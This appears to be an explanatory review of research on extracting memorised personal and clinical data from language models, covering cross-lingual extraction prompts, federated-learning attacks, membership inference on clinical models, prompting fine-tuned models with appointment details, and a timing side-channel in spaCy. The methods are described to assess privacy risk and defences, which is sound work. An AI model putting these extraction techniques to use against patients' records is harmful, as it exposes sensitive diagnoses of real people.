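An attacker can draw out personal details with a prompt in a different language from the original document. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web passages from the Pile that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. They had another model translate the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They then gave 200 tokens of each version to seven models and checked whether each model wrote the correct detail next. They found no copies online of any of the 600 translated passages they sampled, so the models had probably never seen those translations.

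Translated prompts worked for every model, but they worked much better for models with multilingual training. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B produced 548 correct Twitter handles from the English passages and 501 from the Italian ones. GPT-J, which learned mostly from English, produced 726 correct email addresses in English and 121 in French. A model can often guess a handle from a name in the passage, so phone numbers are a better test of memorisation. Llama 3.2 3B produced 388 correct phone numbers in English and 111 in French, while GPT-J produced 495 in English and 18 in French.

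The next-token explanation still applies, because a phone number is the same string in every language. If the model represents a French passage in much the same way as the English original, it may predict the same number next. The researchers compared the multilingual models' internal representations of passages and their translations, and found that they were usually most alike in the middle layers. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not alter those layers to see whether the leaks stopped.

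The exact wording mattered more than the language. When the researchers paraphrased the passages in English, the models produced about a quarter to a third as many correct handles and email addresses. Paraphrasing them in another language reduced the number to about a tenth. A close translation therefore tends to be a better prompt than an English paraphrase, and an attacker who remembers only the gist of a document can mount only a much weaker attack.

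English prompts always recovered the most, so an attacker who has the original passage gains nothing by translating it. Translation helps when a defence works only in English. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers made a model "unlearn" a fact in English, but people could still recover it in Spanish or Chinese.

### One participant in shared training attacks another

Hospitals that want to train a model together without pooling their records can use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. Each hospital then receives the combined model, including anything the model has memorised from the other hospitals' records.

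Hu and colleagues simulated five participants who fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents. One participant took the words that came before personal details in its own files and used them as prompts, since another court's files were likely to contain similar phrases. With about 71,000 of these prompts, each repeated 15 times, it recovered between 20% and 31% of the personal details that only one particular victim held. The highest result, 56.6%, took about 45 million queries.

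These percentages probably overstate the danger. An item counted as extracted if any reply to any prompt began with it, so the attacker might learn a birthday without learning whose it was. Names, addresses and birthdays were recovered most often, and more than a million attempts will produce some common names and dates by chance. In one test, the fine-tuned model produced about 2,480 of the victim's details, and the original model, which had never received the participants' files, produced 1,801 of those same details. Masking the personal details before fine-tuning reduced the recovered items only from 2,034 to 2,017.

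The original model may have learned from the same public court documents in pretraining. To test this, the researchers repeated the attack on two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal texts, and it still recovered 23% and 26%. Lucky guesses could also account for part of that. The attack recovered no medication records, which the researchers attribute mainly to their scoring, which required an exact match. A long list of drugs reproduced with one word changed would have received no credit.

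## Can a model trained on patient notes be made to reproduce them?

The first researchers who tried to extract patients' conditions from a model trained on hospital notes mostly failed. Recent experiments on larger models, which generate text instead of filling in missing words, have recovered some diagnoses and long passages copied from the training data. In the most successful experiment, the attacker needed little more than the details on an appointment reminder, but the model had been trained on identifiable notes three times over.

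### The early attempts on BERT

In 2021, the usual model for medical text was BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Researchers wanted to share versions of BERT trained on patient notes. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tests whether sharing such a model would be safe if the notes contained patients' names.

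"Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?" (Lehman et al., 2021) used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records with the names removed. The researchers gave every patient an invented name, trained BERT on about 1.2 million notes from 27,906 patients, and then tried to find out from the model which conditions belonged to which name.

The first attack gave BERT a sentence saying that a named patient had a certain condition, with the condition left blank. The researchers ranked every possible condition by how well it fitted the blank according to BERT. For the hospital's diagnosis codes, this ranking had an average AUROC of 0.61, which is better than guessing. But ranking the conditions from most to least common, without using the patient's name, gave an AUROC of 0.93.

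The list did so well because the records used 6,841 different codes, most patients had only a few of them (about 14 on average), and a small number of conditions were very common. A list with high blood pressure near the top and thousands of rare disorders at the bottom is roughly right for almost everyone. Halloran's nephew would learn nothing specific to her from it, and her porphyria would be near the bottom.

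The second attack was white-box. The researchers trained a separate classifier on BERT's internal representations of sentences that paired a name with a condition, to predict whether each pair was correct. The classifier scored 0.92. When they removed the names from the sentences, the score rose to 0.93, so the classifier had mainly learned which conditions were common. They also trained classifiers for one condition at a time, so that knowing which conditions were common could not help, and these scored between 0.44 and 0.58.

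BERT had little chance to connect names with conditions, because only 0.3% of the sentences contained the patient's last name. The researchers therefore trained another version on artificial sentences, each stating that a named patient had one of their conditions. Even this model did worse than the list of common conditions, scoring 0.78 against the list's 0.93.

Lehman and colleagues also copied the GPT-2 attack by generating 500,000 samples of text and searching them. Of the sentences that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also mentioned a condition the patient had. These matches are weak evidence of a leak, because Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, found that 28.3% of the same sentences mentioned a condition the patient did not have.

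Vakili and Dalianis suspected that the samples were too badly written to show what BERT had memorised. They generated more fluent text from the same model, but wrong pairs still outnumbered right ones, by 29.3% to 25.5% with the method that found the most right pairs. About a tenth of the sentences that seemed to link a patient to a condition did so only because they contained "Max", which is both a name and an ordinary word. Vague conditions such as pain made up much of the rest. The researchers found a few passages that BERT had probably memorised, but an attacker without the original notes could not have told these from the wrong ones.

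Neither paper treated this as proof that such models were safe to share. Lehman and colleagues had tried only fairly simple attacks and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### Membership inference on clinical models

Researchers have also tried membership inference, the easier task of telling whether a given text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) compared BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 after training all three on hospital notes. The simplest attack labelled a text as training data if the model's error on it was lower than its average error on the training text. A white-box version used the gradients, which show how training on the text would change the model's weights.

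The researchers scored each attack by taking the percentage of training text it flagged and subtracting the percentage of unseen text it flagged. Random guessing would score zero. The highest score was about 7 percentage points, for the white-box attack on GPT-2. An attack with that score might flag 57% of the training text and 50% of the unseen text, so it would be wrong about a snippet almost half the time. The attack worked better when the researchers averaged the model's error over all of a patient's text. Patients with rarer diseases may have been more exposed.

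Llemr, a newer model that answers questions about patients' records, did not leak much more. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack could tell 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in its training data apart from 10,000 others. The AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. When they set the attack to flag 1% of the unseen pairs, it flagged 1.46% of the training pairs.

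In that balanced test, about 59% of the flagged pairs were training data. If only one in a hundred of the tested pairs had been training data, that share would have been about 1.5%. Paraphrasing the pairs hardly changed the results, so the attacker did not need the exact wording. This attack judged each pair separately, but the results from Jagannatha and colleagues suggest that an attacker with many questions about the same patient could do better by combining them.

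### Larger models copy their notes

Models that write text one token at a time are easier to attack because the attacker can give them the start of a note and see whether they reproduce the rest. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested several medical models this way. One of them, Me-LLaMA, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 further pretrained on medical text that included the MIMIC-III notes.

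Given 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III note, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2 without the medical training. The Llama 2 model was smaller, with 7 billion weights against Me-LLaMA's 13 billion, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result shows that Me-LLaMA had memorised notes, but not how much harm that could do, because MIMIC-III contains no real patient names and some of the copied text was probably standard phrasing.

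Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, teaching them to suggest diagnoses from the doctor's account of the illness and the laboratory results. After fine-tuning, one of the models, a version of Llama 3 already trained for chat, gave a correct diagnosis as its first suggestion in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%.

It also copied more of the records. The table shows how often this model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens.

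| Length of the prompt taken from the record | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model (middle column) had presumably never seen these records, so its 7.24% must come from text that is predictable or that repeats something in the prompt. About a quarter of the fine-tuned model's result with 500 tokens may therefore not be memorisation.

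Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model produced 3,192 pieces of identifying information that also appeared in the matching patient's record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names can include doctors as well as patients, and Li and colleagues do not say how many of these details the model would have produced from the same prompts before fine-tuning. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many patients an attacker could identify.

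They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the usual definition of PHI. Of these, 19 described a history of abusing alcohol or other substances, and 32 revealed which relative had given the patient's medical history to the staff. Software that looks only for names, dates and addresses would miss these details.

### A test with few exact names

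Fine-tuning on hospital documents does not always expose the people in them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German discharge letters to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. They then tested whether the models would produce a person's name when given the 50 tokens before it, which an attacker could get from a redacted copy.

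With one attempt per name, the seven fine-tuned models each produced between 1 and 40 correct names. Before fine-tuning on the letters, they had each produced between 1 and 51, and the number rose in only two of them. Most of the correct names were therefore probably guessed or worked out from the surrounding text. Larger models tended to guess more names correctly even without fine-tuning.

Repetition also mattered less than in most earlier work. In one model, the number of times a name appeared in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each adjustment to its weights about ten times larger.

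A likely reason is that the names appeared only in the model's input, and never in the follow-up plans it was trained to generate. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than how often it occurs. But the Yale models were also trained to generate something other than the notes they were given, and they still copied a good deal. One team counted exact names and the other counted any run of 30 tokens, which may account for much of the disagreement.

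### The family-practice experiment

The attacker in both of those tests had part of the patient's document. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied what someone could learn without it. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained the patients' names and other identifying details. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or an abortion.

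The researchers simulated six attackers. The first knew a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. The second also knew the name, and the third had a partial list of medicines, excluding any that would reveal the diagnosis. The fourth had the patient's name, date of birth, most recent visit date, provider and practice location, which the researchers call encounter information. Billing staff can see these details, as can a relative who opens an appointment reminder. The last two attackers also had part of the latest note.

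For each attacker, the model wrote one note about each patient, always choosing the most probable next token. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the note said that the patient had the diagnosis. GPT-5 often wrongly inferred a diagnosis from symptoms, so a person checked all 1,084 positive judgments based only on symptoms and reversed 890.

To tell leaks from good guesses, the researchers chose 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half had notes in the training data and half did not, and about half of each group had the diagnosis. They matched the groups for age, sex and number of notes, so if the model did better on the training patients, it was probably because it had trained on their notes.

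The table gives the AUROC for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker supplies | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public details | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Public details and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Public details, name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Encounter information | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Encounter information and reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
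| Encounter information, reason for the visit and account of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With public details, the model did about as well as chance on patients both inside and outside the training data. Adding the name and medicines helped a little, and helped almost as much for patients outside the training data as for those in it. With encounter information, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for the training patients. The gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, so the attack scored only about 0.62 and 0.50 on patients outside the training data.

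Depression and anxiety leaked much less, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67 from encounter information. Almost half of the patients in the training data had depression, and about two-thirds had anxiety. The model may therefore have mentioned these conditions so often that a mention was weak evidence that a particular patient had them.

These scores exclude notes that gave no clear answer about the diagnosis. With encounter information, only 76 of the 200 notes for training patients said whether the patient had had an abortion. The published figures suggest that roughly 100 of the 200 patients had an abortion on record and that about 64 of them were among those 76, so the attacker would have learned nothing about more than a third of the patients with an abortion on record. A relative interested in only one person could easily get no answer. However, the researchers made only one attempt per patient,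 and more attempts might have produced more answers.

### Template wording and copied-forward notes

When the attacker supplied encounter information, 95.9% of the notes the model wrote contained at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's real notes. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different documents, so details of the latest appointment were enough to reproduce text from earlier visits. When the attacker also supplied the reason for the visit and the account of the illness, 85.6% of the generated text was copied, compared with 4.8% when the attacker supplied only public details.

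Much of the copied text was harmless. After the encounter-information prompt, 36% of the memorised tokens were template wording, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient does not have. In the section that reviews the body's systems one by one, the share was about 87.5%. Of the copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Counting every copied passage as a breach of privacy would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

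The passages about a patient's past illnesses and current complaint were more worrying, because most of them were medically revealing and unique to that patient. Staff also often copy these passages from one note to the next. If a doctor described Halloran's porphyria and colleagues pasted the description into her next five notes, a model trained three times on each note would process the same description 18 times.

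Among the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. This fits the usual finding that repetition increases memorisation, but Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model without the duplicates, so they could not measure how much the duplication mattered. Removing duplicates would probably reduce the leak but not end it, because the other 62.5% of these passages appeared in only one note.

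### How often would a positive answer be right?

When the model used encounter information to write that a training patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. This positive predictive value (PPV) comes from a test in which 50.5% of the patients had the diagnosis. In the whole training cohort, 7.79% of patients had it, so the PPV there would be lower.

The PPV formula given earlier is easier to use here when written as odds, with $\pi$ again standing for the share of patients who have the diagnosis:

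$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

In the test, the left side was 0.98 / 0.02, or 49 correct answers for every wrong one. The odds of having the diagnosis were 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02, so TPR / FPR was about 48. In the training cohort, the odds of having the diagnosis were 0.0779 / 0.9221, or about 0.084. Multiplying these odds by 48 gives about 4 correct answers for every wrong one, which is a PPV of about 0.80.

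This calculation assumes that the model's error rates would be the same in the wider cohort, which might not be true. The test compared patients of similar age and sex, but the cohort includes many men. The model would presumably make fewer false claims of an abortion about men, in which case 0.80 is too low.

A bigger problem is the small number of cases. The 0.98 seems to depend on one wrong answer among roughly 60 positive ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.91 to 1.00. Starting from 0.91, the same calculation gives a PPV of 0.46. For HIV, there were no false positives, but the interval goes down to 0.89. Only 0.99% of the training cohort had HIV, so a PPV of 0.89 in the test would become about 0.09.

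The attacker may also not know whether the target's notes were in the training data. If they were not, the model's answer is little better than a guess, and the answer may not show this. The nephew would have to know that Halloran's practice had supplied notes for the model, which a billing employee there might well know.

### Why the newer attack found more

The family-practice result is consistent with the early work on BERT, because nearly everything about the newer experiment made extraction easier. The standard BERT has 110 million weights, about an eightieth as many as Qwen3.5-9B, and is poorly suited to writing documents. Jagannatha and colleagues had already found that GPT-2, which is better suited to writing them, leaked more than BERT when they trained both on the same notes.

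The scores also measure different things. Lehman and colleagues mostly ranked thousands of conditions for one patient, so knowing which conditions were common helped a lot. Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients who had a given condition with similar patients who did not, so that knowledge was almost useless. The closest equivalents in the BERT study are the single-condition classifiers, which scored about 0.5.

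The prompt's format probably helped too. In the family practices' standard layout, the visit details come just before the reason for the visit. The encounter-information prompt reproduced the visit details from the patient's latest note and stopped where the reason should begin. The less informed attackers used a plain list of facts followed by a short label. The large jump between the third and fourth attackers may therefore come partly from a prompt that looked more like the training data. Someone who knew Halloran's appointment details but had never seen one of the practice's notes might do worse, although another patient could learn the layout from their own notes.

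Training also made a large difference. After the third pass through the notes, the model's average prediction error was about 75% lower on the training notes (0.112) than on notes from other patients (0.447). The equivalent gap for GPT-2 in the 2020 attack was about 10%. The error on other patients' notes was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and then rose. Stopping there would have produced a model that predicted new notes better and had probably memorised less. Ronaghi and colleagues report the attacks only on the model after its third pass.

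Other choices limit how far the result applies to hospitals. The model was trained on identifiable notes, but many hospitals would de-identify them first. All the patients had sensitive diagnoses, because the researchers wanted to study the people a leak could hurt most. The researchers also tested a base model with no chat training, and a chat model might refuse to write a note about a named patient.

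Chat training may not remove the problem. The model in the Yale experiment already had chat training, and it still copied records after being fine-tuned on them. Li and colleagues took a medical model that had memorised parts of clinical guidelines, fine-tuned it on exam questions, and found that much of the memorised text remained. Of the memorised passages they extracted from either version with 500-token prompts, 87% came from both. Those passages were from public guidelines rather than patient notes, and nobody was trying to make the model forget them.

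Ronaghi and colleagues present their findings as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do, which seems right. A hospital that trains a model on identifiable notes cannot rely on the failed attacks on BERT to conclude that its own model is safe, but it also cannot assume that its model would leak as much as the one they studied.

### Health records made of codes

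Some medical models learn from lists of codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results instead of written notes. They predict the next code in a patient's history as a language model predicts the next word, so they can memorise patients' records too. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) developed six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which was trained on de-identified hospital records from the MIMIC-IV collection.

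In the main test, the researchers gave the model part of a patient's history, without any code that directly revealed a sensitive diagnosis, and checked whether the model predicted that diagnosis. When they supplied only the patient's age, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 for the three groups of diagnoses (infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health). With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, it rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

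A patient also counted as exposed if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated histories. No patient met this standard when the attacker knew only the age. When the attacker knew 50 codes, the model flagged 202 patients for a mental health diagnosis. Of those, 72% had one, but the model found only 11% of all patients with such a diagnosis.

Some of these predictions reflected good medical reasoning. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old, although the prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls and a short visit to the emergency department. A doctor might suspect alcohol abuse too, but the evidence is weak, and the model could have memorised the patient's notes.

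To tell memorisation from general patterns, the researchers changed the patient's age but not the other codes. If the prediction disappeared, they took this as a sign that the model had memorised an individual. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction for people of similar ages, so it was probably using a general pattern. The test is not conclusive, because a memorised prediction might remain after a small change in age, and some diagnoses depend on age. A better check is to compare training patients with similar patients outside the training data, as three of the same researchers later did in the family-practice experiment.

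The other tests found little. A membership inference attack did not reliably separate patients in the training data from others, even when given long stretches of their records. When the model came closest to reproducing a patient's real history, the codes it produced were mostly for routine laboratory tests, often with normal results.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both projects, argues in Ouyang's *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* that an attack poses very little risk if it requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone who already has that much of the record, she says, has little reason to attack a model for more. Her argument is a good reason not to worry much about the 50-code attack, but it applies less to someone like the billing employee, who can see part of a patient's file and wants the rest. It does not apply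 to an attack that needs only appointment details.

Average scores can hide a few exposed patients here too. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) proposes a test for models that produce artificial patient records for researchers to share. It involves adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. The label is unrelated to the patient's health, so a model can't infer it from the other codes. If the model predicts the right labels for its training patients much more often than chance, it must have memorised something about them.

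Researchers tested whether patients' labels could detect memorisation, using a small model that they had overtrained on 1,000 patients to make it memorise them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete confidence in the right label, the model averaged 0.97 for those patients and almost exactly 0 for 28,560 others. Given enough of a training patient's history, it also reproduced the next 100 codes almost perfectly. Because the model was overtrained, the result shows only that the labels can detect severe memorisation. The researchers have not yet tested a model with normal training, or whether the patients whose labels a model predicts most confidently are also the ones whose medical histories it would reveal.

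## Does a redaction model leak the identifiers it was trained to find?

Developers train a redaction model on documents with every name, address and patient number marked. If the model memorises part of those documents, it may well memorise the identifiers, because training adjusts its weights to pick them out. Most attacks on such models have found only weak signs that a particular identifier was in the training data. However, a timing flaw in one software library let researchers tell almost perfectly which passwords were in the training data.

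### How a redaction model learns

Most redaction models perform named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding names, places and similar items in text. To turn Halloran's note into a training example, a staff member marks "Ingrid Halloran" as a name, "7730418" as an ID and "Skerra" as a place. The model gives each token a score for every possible label, including one for tokens that are not identifiers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores of the labels the staff member chose. Developers usually start with a model already trained on public text, so a few hundred marked documents can be enough.

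The training documents must contain identifiers, but these don't have to be real. The 2014 i2b2 corpus, a standard test for medical redaction, contains 28,867 marked identifiers in 1,304 records from 296 patients, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* explains that the corpus's creators replaced the real identifiers with realistic invented ones before releasing it. A model trained on i2b2 therefore cannot reveal a real patient's name, but researchers can still check whether it has memorised the invented identifiers.

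Some hospitals keep the real identifiers in their annotated collections. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* describes a collection at the Medical University of South Carolina whose creators marked the identifiers without replacing them, so they have not made it public. A leak from a model trained on a collection like this could harm real patients.

### Labels or rewritten text

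Many redaction models output only labels and scores. *RedactionBench* (2026) includes two such models, with about 66 million and 278 million weights, which assign each token a label from a fixed list. Software then masks every token labelled as an identifier. A model like this cannot continue a note from its opening words, so an attacker cannot prompt it and search the output for names. The attacker has to supply a guess, such as "Ingrid Halloran", and see how confidently the model labels it.

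This is membership inference, but it can become extraction if the attacker can try every plausible value. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) tested this on models that sort whole texts into categories. They planted artificial sentences in the training data, then took copies with some words missing and used the model's confidence in the correct category to work out those words. They succeeded "to some extent", so a model can leak words from its training data even if it doesn't generate text.

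Other redaction models are generative. They write a new copy of the document with placeholders where the identifiers were, so an attacker can also try the sampling and prompting attacks that work on other language models. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed instruction-response pairs from a fine-tuned model by comparing its predictions with those of the model before fine-tuning. In a redaction model's training data, the instruction would contain the original note.

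However, developers usually train a generative redactor to produce only the redacted copy, in which the names no longer appear. The models fine-tuned on German discharge letters also never had to write the names in their input, and they memorised few of them. A generative redactor may therefore memorise fewer identifiers than its training data would suggest, although an attacker has more ways to extract those it does memorise.

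### Ranking candidate secrets by confidence

Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*, attacked spaCy, a widely used open-source NER library. They imagined a company that takes spaCy's public model, trains it further on private documents so that it recognises new kinds of secret, and sells access to it. Customers send in text and receive labels with scores. The attacker is a customer who knows the sentence around a secret in the training data and has a list of possible secrets.

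The attacker puts each candidate into the sentence, sends it to the model and records the score. The model will probably be most confident about the version it was trained on. If $R$ is the list of candidates and $\Pr(s[r])$ is the score for candidate $r$ in sentence $s$, the rank of the true secret is

$$\text{rank}(r) = \frac{|\{r' \in R : \Pr(s[r']) \geq \Pr(s[r])\}|}{|R|}$$

Suppose an attacker has 2,000 possible patient numbers for Halloran and the redacted copy of her note, which still shows the words around the number. If 39 wrong numbers score at least as high as the right one, its rank is 40 / 2,000, or 0.02, because the formula also counts the right number. Random scores would give an average rank of about 0.5. If the right number scores highest, its rank is 1 / 2,000, which Ali and colleagues treat as zero.

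This test is fair only if the candidates resemble each other. Any redaction model will rate "7730418" as more likely to be a patient number than "beekeeper", whether or not it has memorised anything. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) makes the same point about models that generate text, where a high probability is evidence of memorisation only if similar phrases score lower.

Ali and colleagues first trained spaCy on a single sentence containing a password and ranked that password against 2,000 others. The correct password ranked first after fewer than 10 passes through the sentence. They then placed one such sentence in a corpus of about 2,500 documents. The model needed a few more passes but still memorised the secret, whether it was a password, credit card number, phone number or IP address. The strongest passwords took longest, at about 40 passes.

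An attacker might get closer to the right answer even if it is missing from the list. The spaCy model represents a word partly by its first character, its last three characters and its "shape", a pattern that records where the capitals, small letters and digits are. In a test with a million candidates, Ali and colleagues found that passwords sharing these features with the true one tended to score higher, but they showed this only for models trained on one sentence for 75 passes. An attacker could in principle start from a high-scoring candidate and adjust it step by step, though Ali and colleagues did not try this.

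### The test on medical records

In a more realistic test, Ali and colleagues trained spaCy on 785 records from the i2b2 corpus and kept 511 for comparison. They then checked whether the model gave higher scores to identifiers from the training records than to those from the other records, with each identifier in its original sentence.

AUROC was highest for locations, between 0.7 and 0.8, and lowest for ID numbers, at about 0.6, with contact details in between. The attack began to work only when the model's accuracy on new records was levelling off, so stopping training at that point might have prevented much of the leak.

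An AUROC of 0.7 would not be enough to find Halloran's patient number. On a list of 2,000 numbers, on average about 600 wrong ones (30%) would score higher than the right one. The attack would be more useful to someone with a very short list, such as a law firm with three names to check, but the answer would still often be wrong.

The medical test also doesn't show that the model had memorised the identifiers themselves. The training identifiers and the comparison identifiers were in different sentences, so the model may have scored the training examples higher because it had learned the sentences. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by adding passwords to the medical records, always after the same phrase. They used that phrase to test both these passwords and others the model had never seen. The attack still worked, and it worked better with 30 passwords in the training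 data than with 150.

They found a similar pattern when they reduced the number of contact details in the training data from 94 to 10. A hospital's model may therefore be most likely to memorise the types of identifier that are rare in its records. Ali and colleagues say that adding more examples of a rare type could reduce the risk. But rarity cannot explain all the differences between types, because locations leaked the most and were far more common in the corpus than contact details or ID numbers.

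### When the attacker does not know the sentence

The attack on spaCy almost stopped working when the attacker used a sentence that differed from those in the training data. Ali and colleagues put the training passwords in four different phrases and tested them with a fifth, and the AUROC fell to about 0.5, close to chance. They suggest that an attacker could try different phrasings with a made-up secret to find the one that makes the model most confident, but they left this for later work. An attacker with a redacted copy of the training documents would already have the original phrasing.

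Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, got better results without the original sentences. They tested six public NER models that different developers had trained on the same collection of news text. For each model, they paired names from the training data with names from elsewhere, put each name into the same sentence, and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the training name scored higher, which is equivalent to an AUROC.

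With the best of 400 invented sentences for each model, the training name got the higher score in 69% to 75% of pairs of final test names, compared with 59% to 70% with the worst sentence. With the name alone, it got the higher score in 65% to 72% of pairs. A sentence that worked well on one model often worked badly on another, so an attacker would have to find a good one for each target.

Some of this difference may come from fame. The training names belonged to people who were in the news and also had an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The comparison names were a random sample of the 7.6 million names in Wikidata, most of which are probably much more obscure. All six models had learned from large amounts of public text before being trained to find names, so they may already have been more familiar with the famous ones. Running the same test on models trained on different news text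 would show how much of the difference came from memorisation.

### Timing the answers

Ali and colleagues' other attack ignores the model's labels and scores and measures only how long it takes to reply. It exploits the way spaCy stores words:

1. When spaCy receives a word, it works out the word's features: its lower-case form, first character, last three characters and shape.
2. It looks for these features in a table of stored text.
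3. If the features are already in the table, spaCy moves on. If any are missing, it adds them, which takes extra time.
4. Training on private documents adds the features of their words to the table, so spaCy later processes those words faster than words it has never stored.
5. The attacker sends a single word, times the reply and concludes that a fast word was in the training data.

The researchers generated 5,000 random passwords and trained spaCy on 2,000 of them. They timed the model on those 2,000 and another 2,000 it had not seen. One version of the updated model averaged 2.08 milliseconds for a training password and 2.44 for a new one. The lowest AUROC for any version they tested was 0.9923. The attacker did not need to know anything about the sentences in the training data.

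Sending a new password once should have added it to the table and removed the timing difference. But the attack had an AUROC of at least 0.82 even when the researchers sent the same passwords a second and third time. Some other part of the software must also have been slower with words from outside the training data.

The weakness affects systems that add words from private training documents to a stored vocabulary and process words missing from it differently. Both spaCy designs that Ali and colleagues tested had it, including one built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models should not have this particular weakness, because they divide text into fragments from a fixed list that fine-tuning does not expand. The researchers suspect that another redaction tool, NeuroNER, may have it, but they did not test it.

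Random passwords were also an easy target. A new password such as "qT7#vB" is likely to have an unusual ending and shape, so spaCy adds several features to its table. A new patient number has the same shape as every other long number, and its last three digits may well be in the table already, so only the full number would be new and the time difference might be smaller. Common surnames are probably already in the public model's table. If so, a fast reply would reveal nothing about the private documents.

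An attacker on the internet would also have to detect a difference of about a third of a millisecond despite varying network delays. The researchers appear to have run their queries on a single system, where the difference was easier to detect.

The flaw is in the software around the model, so a privacy guarantee for the weights would not remove it. Developers can stop private words from entering the table or make every reply take the same time. When Ali and colleagues added a fixed delay for the training words, the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

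The confidence attack is harder to prevent. A company can stop returning confidence scores, but other researchers have developed membership attacks that use only labels. Ali and colleagues also tried replacing the real addresses and phone numbers with random ones before training. The attack then did no better than chance, but the model became much worse at finding real ones, apparently because the random ones did not resemble them closely enough.

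### The NeuroNER study

A year before the spaCy paper, Seyedi, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion using the same i2b2 corpus. In *An Analysis Of Protected Health Information Leakage In Deep-Learning Based De-Identification Algorithms*, they studied NeuroNER and found no evidence that publishing the trained model would be unsafe.

The attacker had the model and every training record, complete except for the patient's name. In one attack, the attacker took three records in which the name occurred at least six times, tried more than 80,000 surnames in its place, and looked for the ones the model scored highest. This could not narrow the possibilities to fewer than hundreds of surnames.

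Another attack used "shadow models", copies that the researchers trained themselves so that they knew which names were in the training data. They used the copies' scores to train a classifier to recognise training names, then applied it to the target model. The true surname ranked 38th in the best case and well below 100th in every other case.

Seyedi and colleagues describe these attacks as failures because none of them identified a patient. But ranking the right surname 38th out of 80,000 puts it in the top 0.05% of the list. An attacker might be able to identify the patient by checking the top 38 surnames against a local newspaper. By comparison, if the spaCy attack had an AUROC of 0.7 on the same list, about 24,000 wrong names would score higher than the right one.

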